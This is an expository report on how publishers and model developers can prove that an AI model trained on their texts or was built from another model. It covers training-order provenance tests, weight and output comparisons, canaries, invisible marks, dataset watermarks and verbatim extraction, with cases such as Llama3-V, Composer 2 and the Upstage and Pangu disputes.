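Ertan and colleagues' argument needs an answer to both the factual question of whether the company used the articles to make its chatbot and the legal question of whether the licence or copyright covers that use. This is because their robustness requirement assumes that a paraphrase is legally equivalent to the original. If it is not, a test that does not flag a chatbot trained only on paraphrases gives the right answer.

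Researchers don't agree on what should count as a member. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a text as a member if the training data contain it or a nearly verbatim version. One practical reason it gives for not going much further is that similarity measures for ordinary prose have trouble separating memorisation from general learning. Yin and colleagues also consider a broader definition that includes paraphrases. An expert report should state which definition it uses, because if the model was trained only on a thorough paraphrase of the publisher's article, the article would be a member under the broader definition but not the narrower one.

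The wording of the licence may settle the matter in the publisher's favour. To reword an article, the company has to copy it and run it through a model. Terms that forbid automated processing would cover that step, whatever happened afterwards. If the terms forbid only "training AI on the articles", the company could argue that it trained on something else. A publisher drafting new terms could avoid this problem by also covering texts derived from its articles.

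Copyright is harder to apply because it protects the way a work expresses something but not the facts it reports. A bare summary of a court ruling may take nothing protected from the publisher's article, while a close rewrite that follows the article's structure and choice of details might take something protected. Fiction gives a claimant more protectable material than news reports do. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), an analysis under EU law, models fine-tuned on translations of historical Dutch prose picked up narrative voice, characterisation and plot, although they never trained on the original wording.

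The membership tests can't show how close the company's version was to the article, but the fine-tuning files can if a court orders the company to produce them. A plain text search could miss the paraphrases, so an expert would have to compare texts by meaning and check how often the publisher's unpublished articles produce equally close matches by chance. Rewording 1,000 articles also leaves evidence such as the downloaded originals, the instructions given to the paraphrasing model and the bill for running it.

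## Can the same kind of test show that one model was built from another?

The same kind of test can show that one model was built from another if the developer of the original model recorded the order in which it trained on its data. A language model memorises the passages it trained on last slightly better than the ones it trained on first, and a fine-tune inherits that pattern. If a rival's model shows the same pattern, the developer can calculate exactly how often it would arise by chance. A publisher can almost never do this for its articles. However, the test can take millions of queries, and a positive result does not show that the rival lacked a licence.

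### Reading the order of training

Training on a passage makes it more probable under the model, and later training removes much of that gain, as Banaei and colleagues saw in OLMo 2. Passages from the end of a run have had less time to fade than passages from the beginning, so the finished model keeps a faint record of the order of its training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) named this effect after the palimpsest, a parchment that scribes erased and reused.

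Suppose the developer suspects that a rival's paid product is a fine-tune of its model. It would run the test like this:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from its own training data, all of the same length, and look up the training step t_i at which its model trained on each passage x_i.
2. Obtain the log-probability that the rival's model assigns to each passage.
3. Rank the passages by log-probability and again by training step.
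4. Compute the Spearman correlation ρ between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In symbols, the score is

φ = ρ(log p_suspect(x_i), t_i), taken over all the sampled passages.

A reference model again removes much of the noise that comes from some passages being easier to predict than others:

φ_ref = ρ(log p_suspect(x_i) − log p_reference(x_i), t_i).

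This test also uses the reference ratio, but the developer must choose the reference differently. The publisher wants the chatbot's own base model as its reference. In a derivation claim, the developer is trying to detect that base model, and subtracting its log-probabilities would also subtract the trace of the training order, so the reference has to come from a separate training run.

### Why shuffling makes the p-value exact

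The argument depends on the developer having shuffled its training data, as developers usually do. A shuffle could have put a sample of five passages in any of 120 orders, all equally likely. If the rival's model is unrelated to the developer's training run, it would assign the passages the same log-probabilities whatever their order. The chance that ranking them by log-probability exactly reproduces the training order is therefore 1 in 120, or about 0.8%.

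With a larger sample, the developer can randomly shuffle the training steps many times and count how many of the shuffled orders correlate with the rival's log-probabilities at least as strongly as the real order.

The p-value follows from this count just as it does for an expert who retrains a chatbot without the disputed articles, but each retraining takes hours and reshuffling a list takes almost no time. Even the reshuffling is unnecessary for this score, because statisticians know how ρ behaves when two rankings are unrelated. For n passages, the quantity

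t = ρ × √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

follows the standard t-distribution, and the developer can read the p-value from it.

The developer's shuffle supplies the random choice that Zhang and colleagues require of a ranking test. The test still works if the rival collected all the sampled passages from the same public websites, because the rival would have trained on them in its own order. Domain spillover, publication dates and syndicated copies do not affect the test either, because they are unrelated to the shuffle. The publisher has no such random choice unless it planted canaries in its articles before publishing them.

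The guarantee holds, however, only if the developer shuffled its training data and reports the order truthfully. If the developer trained on encyclopaedia pages first and program code last, a rival's model that happened to be good at code would look like a derivative. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order within a single phase of training, where the developer did shuffle. A dishonest developer could sort its passages by the rival's log-probabilities and present the result as its training log, which would produce a very small p-value. A court should therefore want an order that the developer published before the dispute, or a log with reliable dates.

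### How well it worked

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 published models with 1 to 12 billion weights, nearly all of them fine-tunes. Their base models came from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers have released the ordered training data. The fine-tuning methods included supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six models according to the paper's abstract, or all but seven according to its tables.

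The correlations behind these p-values were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 passages gives a t of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is too weak to count as evidence. A sample of a million passages gives a t of 10 and a p-value near 10⁻²³. The strength of the result comes entirely from pooling many passages, and no single passage could show whether the rival's model came from the developer's.

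A reference model reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. How much it helps depends on how closely it resembles the suspect model. The table shows the p-values from 20 million query tokens for Pythia-6.9B-deduped, a model trained on data with duplicates removed.

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.001 |
| Pythia-6.9B, trained separately on nearly the same data | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

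The developer may well have a close sibling of its model, such as an earlier version trained in a different order, but an outside expert probably would not have one and would need many more queries.

Of the seven exceptions, three were real failures, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.64. All three were small models of 1.4 billion weights that had lost much of their base model's ability to predict its pretraining text. Their loss on that text was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the base. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% per token, and a loss of 4.5 to about 1%. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a rival can escape detection only by seriously damaging its model. But a company selling a narrow product might not care how well the model predicts general web text, and the name of one of the three, fin-pythia-1.4b, suggests that it was built for finance.

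Ordinary further training was much less of a problem. OLMo trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass over the pretraining data, and a test based on the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 64 million tokens of queries. For OLMo 1.7, after another 2.3 trillion tokens, the test needed 256 million tokens of queries to give a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

The test also correctly cleared six models that had trained in neither of the two Pythia orders, including Llama 3 8B, all with p-values above 0.1. Pythia-2.8B-deduped, however, appears to be mislabelled, and many researchers had relied on that label. Its documentation says it trained on the deduplicated data, but the model's p-value was 0.91 for the order of that data and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the data with duplicates.

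### When the developer has only text

If the rival's interface returns text without probabilities, the developer can give the model the first 16 tokens of a training passage and check whether the next token it produces matches the passage. One attempt gives only a yes or a no, which is a very poor estimate of a probability, but over 3 million passages it was enough to produce a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. Four attempts per passage lowered the p-value to 6 × 10⁻⁷, and sixteen did no better.

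The developer may not be able to query the model at all. For instance, it might have only the posts from a social media account that it suspects somebody is running with its model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this problem.

One test looks for phrases of up to eight tokens that the suspect text shares with the developer's training data, and checks whether the matches come disproportionately from late in the training run. It needed about 1.3 million tokens of text from an unmodified Pythia checkpoint to reach a median p-value of 0.025. For the finished model, which had trained for 43% more steps, the median p-value was still 0.29 with 19 million tokens. The test is useless against a single account, though it might help estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from one model.

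The other approach resembles offline LiRA. The developer goes back to a saved version from near the end of training and repeats the last stretch several times with the data in a different order. It then computes

z = (S_original − mean of S_copies) / (standard deviation of S_copies),

where S is the log-probability of the suspect text under each model. Text from the original model should be more probable under the original than under the copies. With toy models of 3 million weights, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The signal disappeared once the rival had fine-tuned on as many documents as 1% of the original training run. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, 640 tokens from an unmodified checkpoint gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the middle half of the trials ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06. These p-values are approximate, since they assume a bell curve, and the OLMo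 2 figures used only two reshuffled copies.

### What the test costs

Testing a model through an interface that charges by the token is cheap. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, and that the queries would have cost $179.20 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The estimate assumes 8 million passages of eight tokens, with a prediction requested after each of the first seven tokens. That makes 56 million requests, which a rival would probably notice and could easily block. If the weights are available, a single graphics processor can score a million passages of 64 tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights in about 75 minutes.

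The larger burden may be that the developer has to show an expert its training data in the order it was used. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to do this because of copyright liability and competition. A developer that sues over its licence could face claims from people whose text is in its dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the positions of the Wikipedia articles. Using a random subset weakens the test but keeps the p-value valid.

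### What dependence leaves open

A small p-value shows that the rival's model depends on the developer's training run, but not how that dependence arose. It could have arisen in several ways that are innocent or would at least require a different legal claim.

The rival may have had permission, or it may have started from a third company's fine-tune without knowing which model that fine-tune was built from. In the second case, the developer has to show that its terms bind the rival too.

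Distillation is harder to classify. Text-only tests work, so the text a model generates must carry some trace of its training order. A rival that trained its own model on a lot of the developer's output might therefore test positive without ever having had the developer's weights. The experiments did not include distilled models, so nobody should rely on the test to detect distillation or rule it out.

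The test also identifies the order of the training data, not a particular set of weights. Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights all matched the same order, so a positive result could not show which of them a rival had fine-tuned. A new model trained from scratch on published data in the published order should also test positive. This matters for open research models but hardly at all for a commercial model whose training order is secret.

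If the developer's model and the rival's are both fine-tunes of Llama 3, the developer should test using only the order of its own fine-tuning data. The rival's model has no connection with that order unless it was built from the developer's fine-tune, so the shared base model doesn't cause a false positive. Kuditipudi and colleagues say that their test applies to any training phase with shuffled data, but their main experiments all used pretraining, and a fine-tuning set has far fewer passages to pool.

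Whether building one model from another is a breach depends on the licence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* lists the usual restrictions on commercial use, modification and redistribution, sometimes with a requirement to share revenue. Meta's terms for Llama 3 require products that use the model to acknowledge that they are "Built with Meta Llama 3". Under that term, proof of derivation and a product page without the acknowledgement would nearly prove a breach. If the licence bars only some commercial uses, the developer still has to prove how the rival used the model.

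### Comparing what the models write

A developer without an ordered training log can compare the two models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* gives both models the same short, hard-to-complete prompts and records μ, the share on which they produce the same next token. Because any two competent models often agree, the tester also measures μ between the suspect and a set of control models known not to be its ancestors. The tester reports derivation only if μ is significantly higher for the alleged parent than for every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

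The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the real derivations, and 90% to 95% of the derivations it reported were real. Choosing the prompts on which models disagree most cut the number needed to about 500, several thousand times fewer than the training-order test needs with text answers.

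The test's weakness is its controls. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one collection of models and below 10% on a more varied one. Using more prompts also lowered precision, because a larger sample makes smaller similarities detectable, some of which come from similar training data instead of shared weights.

Kuditipudi and colleagues compared Pythia-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B-deduped, which was trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while Pythia-1.4B agreed with one of its own fine-tunes on only 77.1%. None of the controls exceeded 65%, so the similarity test would have declared the two independent models related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. That p-value is valid for testing whether the two models agree more often than the controls do, but a court would mistake it for the probability that independently trained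 models would agree this much.

In a lawsuit, the rival would naturally argue that both companies trained on the same public web pages. Comparing outputs cannot rule out that explanation unless the controls include models trained on very similar data, and such models may not exist.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, by Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), addresses cases where a model can have several ancestors. Their method starts with a list of candidates and tests whether all of them are equally distant from the suspect. If they are not, it moves the closest candidate into the "provenance set" and tests the remaining candidates again, until it finds no difference among those left. On a benchmark of 455 models, when two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

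The method's guarantee is that, as the number of prompts grows, the chance of leaving a true ancestor out of the set should stay below a chosen limit, such as 5%. An accused rival cares about the opposite error, where the set includes an unrelated model. The set is sure to exclude unrelated models only if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model, and the two Pythia runs show that this condition can fail. Qiu and colleagues describe such tools as a preliminary screen before more expensive checks, which seems the right use for them.

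Dataset inference began as a way to resolve disputes over who owns a model, and Maini and colleagues later applied it to copyright disputes. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed it in 2021. In that original version, the developer looks for a gap between the suspect model's performance on the developer's training data and its performance on held-back texts from the same source. The held-back texts must stay secret because a rival could train on them and erase the gap, so the developer can't publish them as evidence and still rely on them in later cases. A rival's model might also show the gap if the rival had collected the same training texts independently. The method therefore suits a developer whose training data nobody else has.

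Hardly any of these methods have been tested against an opponent who tries to defeat them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* leaves that for future work, and *Stemma* assumes that the rival may know the general method but will not adapt its model or filter the test queries. A rival that knows it is breaking a licence has good reason to do both.

### Comparing the weights

An expert who has both models' weights can get a much firmer answer. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from independent random weights. Their test gives an exact p-value in much the same way as the training-order test.

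Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and their numbering is arbitrary. The random starting weights determine each unit's role, and fine-tuning leaves those roles roughly unchanged. The test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether matched units tend to have the same number. If the two models started independently, the matching is a random rearrangement, and the p-value is calculated on that basis. To rely on the p-value, the developer needs to trust only its own training process, not the rival's.

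Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture. Of these, 69 pairs were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

A rival can easily defeat this version by renumbering the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that lines up the units of the two models first. It works across different architectures and can show which layers one model took from another. Its output behaved like a p-value on 141 independent pairs, but unlike the first version, it has no proof.

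More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares patterns in two models' weights after removing the structure that training tends to produce in all such models. On the paper's benchmarks, the score separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independent models without error. It also correctly classified three related and seven unrelated public checkpoints. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares how two models' internal calculations unfold. In one test, a rival who knew the method fine-tuned its model to look different on 200 questions of its own choosing. The fingerprint was still detectable when the developer checked with 200 private questions.

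Weight tests treat distillation and shared ancestry differently from the training-order test. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it began from its own random weights, and Thakur and Khoury also group distilled models with independent ones. But two fine-tunes of the same open model count as related, even if neither company used the other's work. A weight test also does not show which model came first, whereas the training-order test gives evidence of this, because a training run cannot leave its order in a model that already existed.

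| Test | What the developer needs | What it knows about errors | A shared ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training order | Its ordered training data, and probabilities or millions of answers | Exact false-positive rate | No false alarm, if it uses only its own phase |
| Output similarity | About 500 to 3,000 answers, and good control models | Rates measured on public models | Likely to look like derivation |
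| Provenance set | Similar answers, and a list of candidates | A limit on missed ancestors | Likely to look like derivation |
| Matching of hidden units | Both sets of weights | Exact, unless the rival renumbers its units | Counts as related |

If a court orders the rival to hand over its weights, the developer should start by matching hidden units. The training-order test is most valuable before that, when the developer can access the rival's model only through an interface.

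### What settled the public disputes

Four accusations about the origin of a model have attracted wide attention since 2024. Records or admissions resolved three, and the fourth remains open.

The Llama3-V case depended on data that only one side had. In 2024, a team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images, and other developers noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the two had the same structure and configuration file. By itself, that shows only that code was copied. Both names suggest that the models descend from Meta's Llama 3, so similar weights would also have been weak evidence that one was built from the other.

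Llama3-V's ability to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, was damaging evidence. In SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua explains that his team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and had never published the data. Llama3-V even made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua team's model. The students apologised and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024).

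In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer had intercepted the tool's network traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the company confirmed the connection the same day. Only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2 came from the base model, so the connection might have been hard to detect by comparing the models' outputs.

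Cursor's model was derived from Moonshot's, and the use was licensed. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor had access through "an authorized commercial partnership" with a hosting company, Fireworks AI. VentureBeat still raises the possibility that the launch did not meet the licence's attribution requirements. Even a perfect provenance test would not have shown whether Cursor had permission or gave the required credit.

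A similarity score can mislead, as the accusation against the South Korean company Upstage shows. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required models trained from scratch. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another company, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. His evidence was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the signal between a model's layers. The next day Upstage disclosed training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a livestreamed public session, Digital Today reports. The accuser apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

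Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained the error. The original measure was cosine similarity, which is high whenever two lists of numbers are mostly positive and clustered around similar averages, as LayerNorm weights are in most models. Once the analysts subtracted each list's average, the correlation between Solar and GLM was only about 0.01. A known fine-tune of GLM scored about 1.0, and Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, scored 0.02. Phi also had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with both Solar and GLM, so a comparison with one unrelated model would have shown that the high similarity was not evidence that Solar was built from GLM.

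Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is the unresolved case. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how spread out each layer's attention weights are and compared models by how that spread changes from the first layer to the last. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models tested fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

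That comparison is better than the first one against Upstage because it has a baseline, but the baseline is weak. Correlations within the Qwen family went as high as 0.9, and each curve has only one point per layer. The paper gives no false-positive rate for similarly designed models that different companies trained independently.

Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that it had developed Pangu independently and had not simply continued training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei answered that it had properly licensed and marked its open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei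 reused some of Alibaba's code but little evidence about the weights, a distinction that Upstage's chief executive also drew in his own defence. HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub.

Better evidence is possible. Both companies have released the weights, so anyone could run the version of the hidden-unit test that allows for different architectures. Alibaba could run the training-order test from its own logs, and Huawei could open its training records, as Upstage did.

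## Do marked texts and verbatim extraction give stronger proof?

Both give stronger proof when available. If the publisher plants a random mark in an article before publication, it can calculate the test's false-positive rate exactly. If the chatbot reproduces a long passage word for word, chance is a very poor explanation. But the publisher can't mark articles the company has already copied, and nobody can extract most of the text a model trained on.

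Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership tests as proof, but they accept canaries, watermarks and verbatim extraction, which don't require guessing how the chatbot would have scored the article without training on it. Canaries and watermarks work on the same principle as the training-order test, because the publisher makes a random choice that can affect the chatbot only through training on the marked text.

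### An identifier drawn at random

Suppose the publisher had added a random three-digit identifier, from 000 to 999, to each article. To test an article, an expert puts each of the 1,000 possible numbers in the identifier's place and ranks them by the probability the chatbot assigns to them. If the chatbot never trained on the article, the real number has at most a 0.1% chance of ranking first.

In general, if the test counts as positive when the real string ranks among the top k, then

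FPR ≤ k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of strings that the publisher could have drawn. The proof takes two steps. In any one model, however badly trained, at most k strings can rank in the top k. The publisher's draw therefore had at most k chances in |X| of landing on one of them. The chatbot may well find 123 more probable than 847, because people type it more often, but the publisher was no more likely to draw 123.

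The bound holds only if the publisher drew the string at random before publication and the choice of string affected nothing else the chatbot trained on. A visible identifier that other websites quote would break the last condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a random-looking string in a part of the web page that readers don't see, so that nobody has a reason to repeat it. Someone who copies the whole page will still copy the string, so a positive result shows that the chatbot or its base model trained on the publisher's page or a copy of it, but not who made the copy.

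The publisher must also be able to prove which string it drew. Otherwise it could query the chatbot first and then claim to have drawn the top-ranked number. An archived copy of the page, or a sealed record given to a third party before publication, would be enough proof.

The 0.1% false-positive rate applies to one article. If the publisher tested 1,000 articles that the company had never used, it should expect one identifier to rank first by luck. The publisher could instead count how many identifiers rank first, since six or more would do so by chance only about 0.06% of the time. Or it could put one longer string in every article. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a nine-digit identifier, which has a billion possible values and so would rank first by chance one time in a billion. The expert can estimate the rank from a random sample of the alternatives without scoring them all.

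We can't tell from this how often the test would catch a company that did use the articles. A chatbot trained once on one article probably retains almost nothing of three digits at the bottom of the page.

### How much repetition a trap needs

Mapmakers used to draw nonexistent streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted an invented passage into each of several thousand books in the training data, varying the passage's length and how often it appeared in the book. They then compared these traps with similar passages left out of training. The table gives the AUC of a test that uses another model as a reference.

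| Length of trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated very often were detectable, and even those were detected less accurately than a claimant would want. They were still easier to detect than unmarked books from the same training data, on which existing tests had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.52. Less predictable traps also worked better. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the predictable ones to about 0.8 for the unpredictable ones.

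The experiment also directly measures the effect of coarse quantization, and such measurements are hard to find for ordinary articles. Storing the model's weights at 8 bits per number instead of 32 lowered the AUC from 0.748 to 0.738, and storing them at 4 bits lowered it to 0.697.

An author would not print the same odd passage 1,000 times in a book, but a news site could hide one across its archive. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a widely used type of web crawler picked up a trap that readers couldn't see. However, developers often remove duplicates from their data, which could weaken a method that depends on exact repetition. The results come from pretraining, where all membership tests struggle. A trap should need far less repetition to be detected after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

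### Invisible marks in a fine-tuned model

The most relevant experiment for the publisher, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is by Li and colleagues, who designed marks for fine-tuned chatbots that return only text. Computers have standard characters that take up no visible space on the page, and Li and colleagues build each mark from 32 of them. The visible article stays exactly as the journalist wrote it. The audit has five steps:

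1. A trusted body generates a set of possible marks. The publisher picks one at random, registers its choice and never uses the others.
2. The publisher splits the mark into a "cue" of 20 characters and a "reply" of 12, and spreads them through each article so that the cue is mostly in one stretch of text and the reply in the next.
3. After the chatbot's release, an expert prompts it with a stretch that contains the cue and checks whether the text it returns contains the reply.
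4. The expert repeats this with the unused marks, inserted into the same articles.
5. The expert ranks the real mark against the unused ones by the number of replies each produced.

The ranking test also applies to marked texts. If the chatbot never trained on the real mark, that mark has at most a 1% chance of ranking first against 99 unused marks.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models with 7 billion weights on blog posts, poems and news stories. Each fine-tuning set had 1,000 documents, of which 40 (60 in one case) carried a mark. They tried five marks for each combination of model and collection, and the ranking test detected 29 of the 30, a reported true-positive rate of 96.7%. The unused marks produced no replies in more than 100,000 attempts, so the reported false-positive rate was 0%. The guaranteed limit on false positives is still 1% with 100 candidate marks, though the expert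 could lower it by testing more unused ones.

The reply rate depended heavily on the number of marked documents. In Mistral, one of the two models, the share of prompts that produced the reply on news stories was 4% with 30 marked stories, 30% with 40 and 77% with 50. Adding unmarked documents had no consistent effect, even when the marked ones fell to 0.25% of the data. For example, Mistral's reply rate on news was about 25% with 1,000 documents in total, 74% with 3,000 and 25% again with 9,000. When the fine-tuning set also contained other publishers' marks, up to 50 different marks in all, the reply rates stayed the same or rose.

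However, the estimate of how often the audit would miss real use is too low. Li and colleagues assume that each prompt has an independent chance of producing a reply, which puts the probability of getting no reply from Mistral with 40 marked news stories at about 10⁻²⁵. Yet in that setting, one of the five marks never produced a reply. A model apparently can fail to learn some marks, and more prompts can't fix that. The publisher would do better to divide its 1,000 articles among several marks, with at least 50 articles for each, and allow for the number of marks when it sets the threshold.

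These results are striking because Li and colleagues used LoRA, which makes ordinary membership tests much weaker. They tested only LoRA and do not claim the method would work after pretraining, reinforcement learning or some kinds of full fine-tuning.

Marks can also disappear before training. These marks survived reconstructions of six public data-cleaning pipelines, although some pipelines may discard a marked article as low-quality text. At most 20 of the 130 invisible characters tested survived in a PDF. Paraphrasing and cleaning aimed at the marks remove them, and some chatbot interfaces drop invisible characters from their answers. These losses make the audit miss real use, but they can't cause a false accusation.

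A publisher could also use marks to trace the source of a copy. If it put one mark in the website version and another in the version it licenses to a news agency, a reply would show which version the chatbot trained on. A test of the visible wording can't tell the two versions apart.

### Watermarks in the wording

The owner can also mark a text by changing its choice of words instead of adding characters. In the best-known kind of watermark, a secret random key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model rewrites the text, slightly favoring green ones. A model that later trains on enough of this text picks up a fainter preference for green words, and the owner can use the key to test for it.

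Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, compared this method with membership tests on a model with 1.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on mixtures of general text and documents about invented events, in which marked documents made up 0.05% to 6.3% of the tokens. When the model had seen enough text marked with a given key, the watermark test made no errors in separating models trained on that text from models that were not. At low exposure, the test performed close to chance.

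The watermark test was no better at detection than most of the other tests. Most loss-based and reference-model tests were nearly perfect on the unmarked versions of the same documents, except when the model had seen very little of them. LiRA also did worse when it had too few reference models. But those tests used extra calibration texts or a pool of other models trained with and without the documents, and the watermark test needs neither. Some comparisons also rest on very few trials, with only two positive and two negative in the smallest.

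Kirchenbauer and colleagues noticed that the standard formula for a watermark's p-value can be wrong, because a model may happen to prefer one key's green words on a particular set of documents. They instead score the documents with many other random keys and rank the owner's key among them. If it comes first among 1,000 keys, the p-value is 0.001. But the owner needs the model's predictions at every position in the documents, which a text-only chatbot doesn't conveniently provide.

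Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, need only the suspect model's answers to test whether it was trained on marked text. They draw 250 pairs of fairly common words at random and have a language model make small edits to the text so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. After training, they collect 20,000 answers from the suspect model and check whether the secret pairs appear together unusually often. The other possible pairs show how often this happens by chance. Suppose that 10% of all pairs appear together often enough to pass the cut-off. A random set of 250 would contain about 25 of them, and if the secret set contains 40, the p-value is about 0.002. The calculation assumes only that the owner drew the pairs at random.

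The experiments used four models fine-tuned with LoRA on three sets of exam questions. At a 5% false-positive rate, the method detected training in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for TRACE, the best earlier method that needs only text. It still worked when the marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. However, exam questions are short and formulaic, and the prompt simply asked for another question, so it is unknown how well the method would work on news articles.

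Some methods that use marked text do not control their error rate. STAMP, an earlier method, publishes one rewording of a text, keeps others private and checks whether the model assigns the published one a higher probability. Huang and colleagues ran it on models that had not trained on the texts and found that its false-positive rate could exceed the stated level. Other methods insert invented facts, which a legal publisher could hardly add to its own reporting. Journalists may also object to a machine changing their wording for a statistical test.

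### Why long verbatim output is persuasive

Suppose the chatbot, given the opening of the publisher's interview with a retired judge, continues it word for word for 50 tokens. A model that assigned each token a typical probability of 5% would produce this exact passage about once in 10⁶⁵ attempts. Even at 90% per token, it would do so only about once in 200. To reproduce the passage reliably, the chatbot must assign nearly every token a probability close to 1, which would not be expected for an unpredictable text it had never trained on. The publisher can make this argument without a reference model or comparison articles.

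Zhang and colleagues turn the argument into an approximate bound:

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|,

where |P| is the number of prompts the tester tried and |U| is the number of passages that could plausibly have followed. It assumes that all of those passages are equally likely beforehand. Nobody can count |U|, but it is enormous for 50 tokens of original prose and tiny for a standard court notice. The prompts must also not contain the answer. A chatbot that someone has asked to repeat a passage will repeat it whether or not it trained on it.

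A model can sometimes reproduce a short passage by ordinary prediction, without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ones exactly. With 10-token endings, it succeeded on 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of passages from after its training cutoff, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. The real share may be higher, because newer passages are probably harder to predict. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Verbatim output therefore needs a comparison with unseen text to show that it is long enough, but the comparison matters much less beyond about 50 tokens of distinctive prose.

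### What researchers have extracted

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book a few characters at a time, each time giving a model 50 tokens and computing the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

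Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the book, and lowering the threshold to 1% raised coverage to 91%. But for most books, extracted passages covered less than 2% of the text. For *Sandman Slim*, by an author who had sued Meta, coverage never exceeded 0.4% in any model at the reported probability levels. A rights-holder therefore can't use the Harry Potter result as evidence about its own work.

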